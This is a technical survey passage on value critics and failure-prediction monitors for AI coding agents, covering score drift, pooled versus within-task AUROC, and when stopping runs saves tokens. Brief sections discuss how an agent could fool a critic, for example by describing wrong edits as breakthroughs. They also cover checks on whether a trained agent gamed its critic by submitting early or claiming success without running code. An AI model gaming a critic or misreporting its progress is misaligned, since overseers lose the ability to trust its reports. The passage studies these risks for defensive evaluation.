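Shen and colleagues' method of restarting the agent from a prefix and counting its successes is called Monte Carlo estimation. It can estimate two quantities. The state value V(h_t) is the value used so far. The action value is the chance of success if the agent takes a particular action a next and then carries on as usual:

Q(h_t, a) = Pr(Y = 1 | h_t, a, π, B − t)

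The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the agent π chooses each action:

V(h_t) = Σ_a π(a | h_t) Q(h_t, a)

Suppose we restart the agent eight times after step 10 of the stale-cache run, when it has just made its sixth wrong edit. Three of the continuations begin by adding a log line, and the other five begin by editing the same file again.

| Next action | Continuations | Successes | Estimated Q | Q − V |
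|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a log line | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.42 |
| Edit the same file again | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| All | 8 | 2 | V = 0.25 | |

The last column is each action's advantage over the agent's usual choice.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of V. The standard error here is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 8), or about 0.15, which is too large to distinguish 0.25 from 0.30. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 470 continuations. Even eight continuations from each step of a 100-step run would require 800 extra partial runs.

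A trained critic spreads this work over many runs. Engineers collect prefixes with their success rates and train a model to minimise the squared difference between its output and each continuation's result, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of eight continuations succeed, an output of f has an average squared error of [2(1 − f)² + 6f²] / 8, which is lowest when f is the success rate, 0.25.

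The same reasoning lets engineers skip the restarts and label every prefix with the result of its own run, 0 or 1. Each label is noisy, but the model averages over many similar prefixes. *TPPO* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, includes a derivation showing that such a critic learns the success rate of the agent that produced the runs. If further training changes the agent, the correct scores change too.

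### Promise and progress

A critic can estimate value with only a small error and still get the direction of change wrong. Suppose the true value rises from 0.50 to 0.55 over one step. A critic that outputs 0.55 and then 0.50 is off by only 0.05 each time, but its estimate falls even though the true value rose.

*AgentPRM* addresses this by training a critic on two targets. The first is promise, which is the action value. The second is progress, which is the change in promise from one step to the next. Leaving out constant factors, the training loss for a step is

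(M_t − Q̂_t)² + β [(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

where M_t is the critic's output, Q̂_t is the label and β, set to 1, weights the second term. In the example, outputs of 0.55 and 0.60 would have the same error on promise as outputs of 0.55 and 0.50, but no error on progress.

The study compares two ways to produce the labels. In the Monte Carlo version, the agent restarts 16 times from each step, and the label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, rather than the average described above. Prefixes with values of 0.25 and 0.70 would both get a label of 1 at least about 99% of the time, so the labels wouldn't show the main advance in the stale-cache run.

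The other version, temporal-difference estimation, needs only 16 complete runs per task and no restarts. Each step's label is the critic's score for the previous step plus a weighted sum of the changes in score from then on, with smaller weights for later changes. The last step's label is the run's actual result. As training repeats, information about the result spreads back to earlier steps.

The researchers tested the critics with beam search, which samples several next actions for each partial run at every step and uses the critic's scores to choose which ones to keep. The table gives the scores for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent when the search kept eight partial runs and tried eight actions for each. The rival critics learned either to judge whole runs or to predict the final result from each step.

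| Environment | Whole-run critic | Value-only critic | *AgentPRM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

Removing the progress term lowered performance, so the term accounts for part of the gain. Monte Carlo labeling used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and led to a score of 70.5, but an averaged label might have done better.

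These tasks are short, with limits of 6 to 20 actions, and each environment has only about 100 test cases. The critic also only had to choose among candidates at the same depth. Detecting a stall is harder because it requires comparing scores from different points in the same run, such as steps 40 and 60.

### Accuracy far from the end of a run

PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a critic alongside the agent. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether that critic can distinguish good actions from bad ones. They took partial runs from a household game and from WebShop, sampled several possible next actions for each, and finished the run several times from each action. They then checked how often the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the results of those runs.

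The rankings were less accurate for prefixes further from the end of the run, and close to chance for the most distant third. This is a problem for a stall detector, because an early alarm saves the most steps.

Liu and colleagues then added a second output to the critic, trained to predict success, and credited each action with the change in that prediction. They used this credit to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent. The table shows the agent's average success rate over four attempts on two sets of tool-use tasks.

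| Credit from predicted success | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25% | 43.97% |
| Change over one step | 39.75% | 31.14% |
| Weighted changes over several steps | 51.75% | 49.12% |

Assigning credit based on how much the critic's score changed after a single step worked worse than assigning no credit. This is probably because the critic's errors are often larger than the real effect of one step, so the changes are mostly noise. A harness that raised an alarm whenever the score fell would have the same problem, which is another reason to define a stall over several steps.

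Liu and colleagues also reduced the weight of this credit when the critic was unreliable. One of their two checks compares the critic's squared error with that of a constant guess. If 40% of runs succeed, always guessing 0.4 gives an average squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so a critic with a higher error gets no weight. Without the two checks, the success rate on BFCL-v4 fell from 51.75% to 48.00%.

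### Why a correct score doesn't drift

A correct value estimate, averaged over all the agent's runs, stays the same from the first step to the last, which anyone with a set of finished runs can check.

The derivation takes three steps:

1. After the next step, the history h_t will have become one of several possible histories h′. The chance of success now is the chance of reaching each h′ multiplied by the chance of success from there, added up: V(h_t) = Σ P(h′ | h_t) V(h′).
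2. The right-hand side is the average value after the next step, so E[V(h_{t+1}) | h_t] = V(h_t). The value may rise or fall, but the expected change is zero.
3. This holds for every history, so it also holds for the average over all runs. The average value at every step therefore equals the average at the start, which is the agent's overall success rate.

The eight continuations illustrate the second step. Three lead to a position worth 0.67 and five to a position worth 0, so the average is still 0.25. Wasted steps don't break the rule, because the earlier value already accounts for them.

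Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) proves this property for models that score partly written text, where the ideal score is the expected final score.

The rule applies only if the average includes finished runs, counted as 1 if they succeeded and 0 if they failed. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed. By step 50, 30 runs have ended, 27 of them in success. The other 70 runs include only 13 future successes, so a correct critic's average score for them is 0.19. Leaving out the finished runs would make the average appear to fall from 0.40 to 0.19, but with them included it stays at (27 + 13) / 100 = 0.40. If agents instead gave up early on hopeless tasks, leaving out those runs would make the average appear to rise.

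The runs must also come from the agent whose success the critic is supposed to predict, under the same budget. If these conditions hold and the critic's average score still rises with the step number, its errors depend on how long the agent has been working, so part of the score is credit for activity or length.

Passing this test doesn't make a critic useful, since one that always outputs 0.4 passes too. Another test is whether the score moves too much. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, proves that the squared changes in value from any point to the end of the run add up, on average, to V(1 − V), where V is the value at that point. If V is 0.4, the expected total is 0.24. A critic whose score moves by 0.1 at each of 100 steps has a total of 1.0, so most of its movement is noise.

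Nikulkov checked whether the model's errors were related to its scores. If the estimates are correct, the current score doesn't predict whether the next change will be up or down. In the trained model, responses with higher scores tended to gain more by the end, so the model only approximated a correct estimate, and its early scores were too close to the average.

### A critic whose score rose with the step number

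The no-drift property helps to interpret a result from *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The paper's critic is a language model that predicts whether an unfinished coding run will pass the project's tests. It first writes up to six criteria for the task and stage, such as whether the agent found the relevant code or checked for regressions after an edit. Lessons from earlier tasks it misjudged guide its choice of criteria. It then grades the run from 1 to 5 on each criterion, citing evidence. The score is the weighted average of these grades, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

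To test whether the score could measure progress, Yao and colleagues randomly chose one run by Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from NVIDIA, for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They scored each run every ten steps up to step 100, using the same six lessons each time for a given task.

| | Step 10 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.431 | 0.852 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.755 | 3.514 |

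The results of the runs were fixed, so an accurate average score would have stayed level. In the main experiment, about 59% of this model's runs succeeded. If that rate also applies here, the average score started too low and ended much too high.

Cross-entropy measures how much probability a prediction gave to the actual outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Always answering 0.5 gives a cross-entropy of 0.693, and the score did worse than that even at step 10. Part of this error arises because a score built from criteria isn't meant to be a probability, but that doesn't explain why the error rose.

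The choice of runs doesn't seem to explain it either. Yao and colleagues chose one run per task at random, regardless of its result. They call the set a matched cohort, which suggests that they kept the same runs throughout, but they don't say how they scored runs that ended before step 100. If they carried the last score forward, a correct average would still have stayed at the success rate. If they dropped finished runs, the remaining tasks were probably harder, so a correct average would have fallen. On the tasks where all eight candidate runs were still unfinished, the selected run's success rate was 62.9% at step 20 and 45.5% at step 80.

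The rise is probably due to the criteria used for scoring. Of the 1,891 that the researchers analysed, 48.2% concerned implementation and 29.0% concerned validation, and a run can't do well on these until the agent has edited and tested something. As the agent works through the usual stages, it meets more of the criteria whether or not its fix is right.

This drift could hide a stall from a harness that waits for the score to stop rising. The mean rose by about 0.05 every ten steps, so the score might keep rising even in a run that is making no progress. Subtracting the average score of past runs at the same step would help. If a run goes from 0.50 at step 20 to 0.60 at step 60 while the average goes from 0.48 to 0.70, the run has fallen below average. But this removes only the average error, so a run with many useless edits could still score higher than one in which the agent has read carefully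 and found the fault.

### Ranking runs at the same step

Yao and colleagues conclude that their critic can compare candidates at the same step but can't serve as a general measure of progress along a run. Comparing candidates requires only that their scores be in the right order. Suppose the critic adds 0.2 to every score at step 40. Runs with true values of 0.3 and 0.6 then score 0.5 and 0.8, and the better run still ranks first. But if the critic adds nothing at step 20 and 0.3 at step 60, a run whose true value falls from 0.5 to 0.4 appears to rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

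In the ranking test, the critic chose one of eight candidate runs for each task, and the agent then finished that run. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Method of choosing | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Trained OpenHands critic, first 60 steps | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Best rival method, using finished runs | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Critic of Yao and colleagues, 20 steps | 64.8% | 68.6% |
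| Same critic, 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The 20-step result best isolates the critic's ability to rank runs. After step 20, the program repeatedly extended the best prefixes, so the 60-step result also reflects the search. Some candidates had finished by step 60, so the critic could assess their final patches.

Much of the critic's accuracy came from comparing candidates side by side. When Yao and colleagues had the model write and apply criteria with only one candidate in view, on a sample of 100 tasks, the average success rate across four cutoffs fell from 67.0% to 63.0% for Nemotron and from 74.8% to 71.8% for Qwen. A harness that monitors a single run has no other candidates to compare it with.

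One part of the search did act on progress. The critic compared each continuation with the prefix it came from, and the program stopped extending any that seemed to have gone backwards. On the same 100 tasks, this rule raised Nemotron's average by 1.5 points and lowered Qwen's by 1.3. With so few tasks, neither difference is convincing.

Yao and colleagues also tested a much simpler signal, the share of the files changed in the reference solution that the agent had touched so far. In one run per task by Qwen 3.5 9B, the signal's AUROC peaked at 0.608, at step 25, so it predicts success only weakly even though it relies on knowing which files the correct fix changes. An agent can open the right file and still write the wrong fix. The navigation potential in *SWE-MILE*, which rewards agents for reading the relevant files, was useful in training, but this result suggests that it would make a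 poor alarm by itself.

In the same runs, the median agent made its first edit at step 22 and first tested an edit at step 28. An alarm raised before then must be based almost entirely on how the agent explores.

### Other ways to fool a critic

An agent that describes each wrong edit as a breakthrough might raise its score without improving its chances of success. Nobody seems to have published a test that measures how a value critic's score changes when an agent's messages are rewritten in a more confident tone and its actions are left unchanged. The closest evidence comes from models that grade steps of written reasoning. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that these models often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. One cause is that the training data has far more positive labels than negative ones, because even a failed solution contains many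 correct steps before its first serious error. *CoLD* (2025) reports that graders of mathematical reasoning give wordier steps higher scores even when the content is the same.

Critics can also be biased towards scoring runs too low. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5 mini underestimated the share of correct steps by about 30 percentage points when steps were longer than 200 characters, compared with 7 to 10 points for shorter ones. It also underrated later steps more than earlier ones. The scores from a critic with this bias would drift downwards during a run and could raise false alarms in healthy runs.

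A critic can also miss the moment when a run goes wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes preliminary experiments in which a PPO critic's score rose when the model adopted a promising approach but didn't fall when the model made an error. Such a critic could raise its score after each of the six edits in the stale-cache run, because each could look like a promising approach.

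#### Another agent's runs

Because value depends on the agent, a critic trained on one agent's runs may misjudge another's. The OpenHands critic in the ranking test was trained on other agents' runs, and its choices were close to random for both models. The study doesn't isolate the cause, and the critic may simply have been weak. SWE-RM, a model that scores finished runs, may have the same problem. It was trained mainly on runs from an older Qwen model, and it trailed the new critic by more on Nemotron (6.0 points) than on Qwen (3.8 points).

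Yao and colleagues tested transfer more directly by swapping the two models' lessons on 100 tasks. Lessons from Qwen, the stronger agent, raised Nemotron's success rate by 1 to 2 points, while lessons from Nemotron lowered Qwen's by 5 to 7.

#### Optimisation against the score

Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates favours good runs, but also runs that the critic overrates. Suppose a critic gives a near-perfect score to 2% of bad candidates. The chance of at least one such error is about 8% among four bad candidates and about 73% among 64.

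This may explain a result in *AgentPRM*. With a 0.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop, the success rate using the critic for whole runs was 19.5% when the search kept two partial runs and tried two actions for each. It fell to 8.0% when the search kept eight partial runs and tried eight actions for each. With the new critic, the rate rose from 30.5% to 62.5% over the same range, so a wider search doesn't always lower the success rate.

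Yao and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B to maximise their critic's scores. The critic scored the first 40 steps of each run, using criteria that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from earlier runs and their test results. The trained agent solved 51.6% of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% for an agent trained on the test results. Among pairs of training runs with different test results, the critic gave the higher score to the run that did better on the tests 60.9% of the time.

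The researchers checked for only two signs of gaming and found neither. The agent didn't submit its work early more often than the comparison agent, and it claimed success without running any program in only 0.4% to 0.6% of runs, about as often as the agents trained on test results. The fixed cutoff also meant the agent couldn't raise its score by working longer. A harness that grants more steps whenever the score rises would remove that protection.

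## Monitors that predict failure from a partial run

A harness can decide whether to stop a run using only a warning that the run will probably fail. A small classifier can give this warning with far less compute than a language-model critic. Engineers usually train the classifier on prefixes labelled with the final result of their run, as they do with some value critics. It estimates the chance of failure, which is one minus the value.

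### What the monitors use as input

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built mainly from counts of the agent's behaviour. The monitor's 115 behavioural features include the number of edits so far, the number of steps since the last test run, and whether the count of failing tests is falling. It also uses compressed versions of the task description, the actions and their results. If the benchmark supplies a reference solution, the monitor compares it with the files and functions the agent has touched. One set of decision trees estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure. When either estimate passes a threshold, the harness stops the run and records the prediction as the result.

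EarlyEval is designed to make benchmarks cheaper to run. On SWE-bench Verified it cut the number of steps by 26.0%. Predicted failures accounted for 15.4 points of that, and predicted successes for the rest. The saving fell to 16.4% without the behavioural features, but only to 24.7% without the reference solution. The test held out one agent at a time but not the tasks, so the trees had already learned from other agents' results on the same tasks. That is reasonable for estimating benchmark scores, but a user's new task has no earlier results to learn from.

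A count ignores the order of the agent's actions. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, keep the order by building a finite-state machine. They replace each message with a symbol for the kind of activity, such as a search or an edit. The machine has one state per activity plus a starting state, and an arrow wherever one activity has followed another in past runs. Each arrow has a probability based on how often agents took it. This gives a measure of how surprising a run is:

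surprise = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(a_t | q_t)

Here T is the number of activities, a_t is the activity at step t, and q_t is the current state, which depends only on the previous activity. Suppose a test run follows an edit 80% of the time and an edit follows a test run 50% of the time. The test run then adds 0.32 bits of surprise and the edit adds 1 bit. The six wrong edits in the stale-cache run, each followed by a test, would average about 0.66 bits per activity, which is normal because healthy agents also alternate between editing and testing. The full classifier also uses other information, including how often the agent visits each state and how many errors it meets there.

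Cho and colleagues also tried a live monitor with two rules, based on how often the agent cycles and how many different states it has visited. On runs by SWE-agent, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.904. But 84.3% of those runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 0.914.

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from the probabilities the model assigned to its own output tokens. The agents run on a laptop, where failed runs drain the battery. For each step, the monitor uses the ten lowest token probabilities, which may show where the model was unsure, along with the number of tokens and the overlap with the previous step. Calculations from recorded coding runs showed that stopping flagged runs at step 5 would have cut the energy wasted on failures by 18% to 19% and lost less than 5% of the successes. However, the signal depends on the model,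 and for a 1.7-billion-parameter model answering questions, the predictions were no better than chance.

Other monitors use the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict failure from the hidden state at the end of each action. This requires access to the model's internals, so a harness can't do it with a model it reaches only through a company's API.

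Ruan and colleagues' harness checks the probe after each of the first six rounds. Because false alarms add up over repeated checks, they chose the six thresholds together, aiming to let 90% of successful runs continue past all six checks. This saved 60.2% of the tokens in the best case, a text-based crafting game called TextCraft. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor meets a stricter target, such as letting at least 99% of successful runs continue, takes 299 successful runs with none stopped, because 0.99^299 is about 0.05.

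In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models as monitors on the text of the last three steps. The monitor outputs only the probability of the label "abort", with no explanation, which keeps the cost of each check to about $0.0002.

| Study | Main input | Test | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Behavioural counts and text | SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% correct on the 34.8% of runs stopped |
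| Cho and colleagues | Order of activities | tau2-bench telecom, complete runs | AUROC 0.941 |
| | | SWE-agent, complete runs | AUROC 0.799 |
| Pham and colleagues | Token probabilities | SWE-bench Verified, first 10 steps | AUROC 0.6–0.7 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Hidden states | TextCraft, first round, two of three models | AUROC 0.81 and 0.86 |
| Liang and colleagues | Text of the last three steps | SWE-bench Verified, step 5, GPT-5.6 Luna | AUROC 0.642 |

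### A bad run or a hard task

Every AUROC in this table is pooled over many different tasks, so part of each score may come from recognising hard tasks. That doesn't help to find a stall, which requires detecting that a run is going wrong.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two bugs from Django, a web framework. One agent tried each bug ten times, fixing the easier one nine times and the harder one once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy bug and 0.9 for the hard one. The ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 pairs of one failure and one success, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

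| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bug | Easy bug | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy bug | Hard bug | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Hard bug | Hard bug | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Easy bug | Easy bug | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| All | | 100 | 90 |

The predictor's pooled AUROC is 0.90, but its within-task AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. So it can't help anyone decide which of the ten attempts at the hard bug to stop.

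The same split works for any number of tasks. Call each combination of a model and a task a unit, and let w be the share of failed–successful pairs in which both runs come from the same unit. Then

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

w = Σ P_u N_u / (Σ P_u × Σ N_u)

Here P_u is the number of failures in unit u, N_u is the number of successes, and A_cross is the AUROC over pairs from different units. In the Django example, w is 18/100 and A_cross is 81/82, so the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

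With two tasks, 18% of the pairs come from the same unit. This share shrinks as a benchmark grows. If a benchmark has K tasks, each with five failures and five successes, each task contributes 25 same-unit pairs, for a total of 25K. Pairing all 5K failures with all 5K successes gives 25K² pairs, so the same-unit share is 1/K, or 0.2% for 500 tasks. In practice the share is lower, because a task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes no same-unit pairs.

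Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated the share for four public collections of repeated runs:

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Same-unit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.0034% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 0.0088% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 | 0.068% |

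The first, second and fourth collections contain coding tasks, and LiveClawBench covers assistant tasks in ten domains. The last collection also has 5,000 runs by a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

More than 99.93% of the pairs in each row compare different units. Where same-task pairs make up 0.068% of the total, a monitor that improved from guessing to perfect ranking within every task would raise its pooled AUROC by only 0.0003 if nothing else changed. Pooled AUROC therefore barely measures the within-task ranking ability that a stall detector needs.

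Many benchmarks record only one attempt per task, so w is zero. Bulut (2026) makes this point about language models solving problems in writing in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. He rebuilt a published hidden-state probe that predicts from the first few tokens whether an answer will be correct. At the fourth token, the probe scored 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them. A measure of each problem's difficulty that ignored the written reasoning scored 0.873 on 192,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1.

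Testing a monitor on unseen tasks doesn't remove the confusion. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe only on tasks it hadn't trained on, but a probe could still learn what hard tasks have in common, such as a long recipe in a crafting game, and recognise that feature in a new task.

### Comparing runs of the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then compared failed and successful runs within each unit. They trained their own predictors on behaviour and text, rebuilt Cho and colleagues' automaton from its description, and ran the released EarlyEval code. The rebuilt automaton scored 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the original's 0.799, so the reconstruction seems faithful.

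| Predictor | Collection | Point in the run | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task and model | SWE-agent | None | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour and text | SWE-agent | 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| | | 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| | | 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| | | 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Behaviour and text | SWE-rebench | 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
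| Automaton | SWE-agent | 1 turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval | SWE-rebench | Before the first action | Up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| | | End of the run | 0.77 | Below 0.58 |

EarlyEval's pooled score was 0.72 before the agent took its first action, so that score can only come from the task. Over the next five steps, EarlyEval's within-task score stayed between 0.45 and 0.52.

Hidden states did little better. Ruan and colleagues had found them much more informative than behaviour, but their scores pooled different tasks. For the two models in the Latent Programming Horizons collection, probes at one to ten turns averaged 0.509 and 0.513 within task. The hidden states did contain a lot of information about which repository the agent was working in, and the probe identified some repositories perfectly.

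A score near 0.5 could also mean the test was too small to detect a real signal. For Laguna-XS.2, the probe test covered 142 units with both outcomes, which was enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53. The test also left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens because of memory limits, so it doesn't cover the long runs in which stalls matter most.

### When the signal appears

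In the SWE-agent runs, within-task scores rose as the agents worked. Some of the rise could come from short runs dropping out, since only longer runs reach turn 10 or 20. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore followed the same 63,657 runs, all at least ten turns long, and the score still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Training a predictor specifically to rank runs of the same task helped only a little, with a score of 0.547 at five turns.

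Even a good monitor can score poorly early in a run. Before the first step, every run of one task by one agent has the same chance of success, so even a perfect monitor would score 0.5 when comparing runs of the same task. It can do better only once the runs diverge in ways that affect their chances. The annotators in *Failure as a Process* placed half of the decisive errors by step 7, which suggests that some runs diverge early, but they knew how each run had ended. Opening the wrong file at step 6 may look sensible until the agent fails to recover from it. FailFast–RestartSmart, a system for restarting failed runs, suppresses all alarms during the first 20 steps.

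The signal was also weaker for stronger models. Among the SWE-agent runs, the within-task score at ten turns was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the predictor's score correlated with model capability at −0.66. The predictor scored 0.832 on the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 on the two strongest. These per-model figures are rough because the collection has only 1,000 same-unit pairs, or about 59 per model. The models also differ in more than capability, so capability may not be the cause. Weak agents may fail in visible ways, such as broken commands, while strong agents fail after orderly work based on a wrong idea. If so, monitors trained on older models will find fewer failures as agents improve.

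### Checkpoints that reveal the length of the run

Some studies test a monitor after a fixed fraction of each run, such as the first 25%. A live harness can't do this, because the run's final length isn't known yet. Cutting runs this way also reveals their final length to the monitor. If the first 25% of a run contains 10 steps, the whole run has about 40. Since failed runs tend to be longer, a classifier can learn to predict failure by counting the steps it is given.

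Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this look-ahead leak with the rebuilt automaton. It scored 0.630 at 25% of each run, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar number of turns visible. The final length alone scored 0.614, so much of the apparent skill at the 25% checkpoint probably came from the leak. Cho and colleagues' own early results, including an AUROC of 0.66 at 25% of SWE-agent runs, have the same weakness. A fair test evaluates each run after a fixed number of steps or tokens, which the harness can count during the run.

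### Issue difficulty and model ability

Many tests also pool runs by different models, so a monitor can score well by recognising weak models. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied this with 3,492 runs in which seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, tried each SWE-bench Verified issue once. The main comparison covers the 2,840 runs still going at step 20.

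Shi and Assunção measured each issue's difficulty without looking at the runs, using the share of 16 other models that failed it. This share predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.92. Their trajectory predictors, which used the text of the run but not the issue or the model's name, reached 0.62 to 0.63.

They then compared runs of the same issue. With one attempt per model, these pairs always involve two different models, so the scores aren't within-task AUROCs as defined here. A predictor that knew only each model's overall failure rate scored 0.72, compared with 0.60 to 0.61 for the trajectory predictors. Splitting the pairs shows why:

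| Pairs from the same issue | Trajectory predictors |
|---|---|
| The weaker model failed and the stronger one succeeded | 0.68–0.69 |
| The stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded | 0.42 |

A monitor that detected trouble in the run should score above 0.5 on both rows. These predictors did worse than chance when the stronger model failed, so they had apparently learned to recognise the models by how they worked. Adding a trajectory score to issue difficulty and model identity barely changed the pooled AUROC in any of the 18 versions Shi and Assunção tried, and for the predictor that read the full prefix the change was −0.001.

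The predictors were fairly simple. Most used word frequencies, and the largest was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a stronger predictor might do better. In a separate set of repeated runs by two Llama models on 522 issues, issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in results, and differences between runs of the same issue by the same model accounted for 42%. Success therefore depends heavily on the particular attempt, but nobody knows how much of this variation between attempts can be detected by step 20.

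### How accurate a monitor must be for stopping to pay

A monitor can be useful without being very accurate if stopping a failing run saves enough tokens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated the required accuracy by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each turn of the simulation, a policy picks an unsolved task and draws one of that task's recorded runs at random. The simulation subtracts the run's tokens from the budget and gives the policy the run's result. The goal is to solve as many tasks as possible before the budget runs out.

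With a limit of 2 million tokens, a policy that preferred tasks needing few tokens and having a high chance of success solved 162 of Qwen3.6's 500 tasks, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. The comparison favours the first policy because it knew each task's average token use from the recorded runs. Its estimates of success came from the other model's results and were updated during the replay.

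Using the rebuilt automaton to stop unpromising runs at turn five didn't help when tested on 250 of Laguna's tasks. Adding this monitor to the task-choosing policy lowered the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but all of these differences could be due to chance. Without that policy, the monitor did no better than taking tasks in turn.

The researchers then replaced the automaton with artificial monitors whose within-task AUROC they could set. Stopping runs early began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors in their tests scored 0.50 to 0.55. If the artificial monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. In the SWE-rebench collection, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

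An invented example shows why the bar can be so high. Suppose an agent would succeed in 80 of 100 runs, each run uses 100,000 tokens, and the monitor flags runs after 20,000. Without a monitor, the agent solves 8 tasks per million tokens. The 80,000 tokens left in a flagged run would produce an average of 0.64 successes if used for new runs. Stopping flagged runs therefore increases the number of successes only if those runs have less than a 64% chance of success.

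| | No monitor | Weak monitor | Better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Successful runs stopped | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Flagged runs that would have succeeded | | 73% | 44% |
| Tokens used | 10.0 million | 9.12 million | 8.56 million |
| Tasks solved | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Tasks solved per million tokens | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.4 |

A policy that chooses promising tasks makes failure harder for a monitor to predict, because fewer of its runs will fail. With a small budget, the agent never reaches the hard tasks. The figures of 0.84 and 0.93 therefore apply only to one collection, two budgets and an alarm at turn five, and aren't a general standard for monitors.

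*StopLoss* reports a more favourable result, although its monitor wasn't much better at ranking runs. Liang and colleagues replayed one run per task and measured the cost per solved task, including monitoring. For GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor lowered this cost by 4.5%. It stopped only about six of 119 failing runs and three of 306 successful ones. Those nine runs were 2% of the total, but stopping them cut spending by more than 5%, so they must have been unusually expensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same benchmark, the monitor stopped no failing runs and saved nothing.

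The savings were larger on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, at 24% for Luna and 31% for Sonnet. But with Luna the monitor also stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. Abandoning hard, expensive tasks can lower the average cost per solved task even if the monitor uses no information about the particular run. The test had only one run per task, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from this. The tradeoff may suit a company with thousands of bugs to fix, but not someone who needs one particular bug fixed.

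Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUROC in the study (0.747, among checks at similar levels of spending) when it judged Sonnet's runs on SWE-bench Verified. It still raised the cost per solved task by 35%, because the judging cost more than stopping the runs saved.

### Failure labels and stalls

All of these savings were measured on replays of recorded runs. A live harness would also need a rule for what to do after an alarm, and a warning or a restart could change the agent's later behaviour in ways that the recordings don't show.

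Most of the evidence also comes from coding. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that results divide between tasks in a similar way in four customer-service domains of tau2-bench, but they didn't test within-task monitors there. A predictor that knew each unit's exact failure rate and scored runs by it could reach a pooled AUROC of 0.941 to 0.976 in these domains. Task difficulty could therefore account for the AUROC of 0.941 that Cho and colleagues reported on the telecom tasks, though this doesn't prove that it did.

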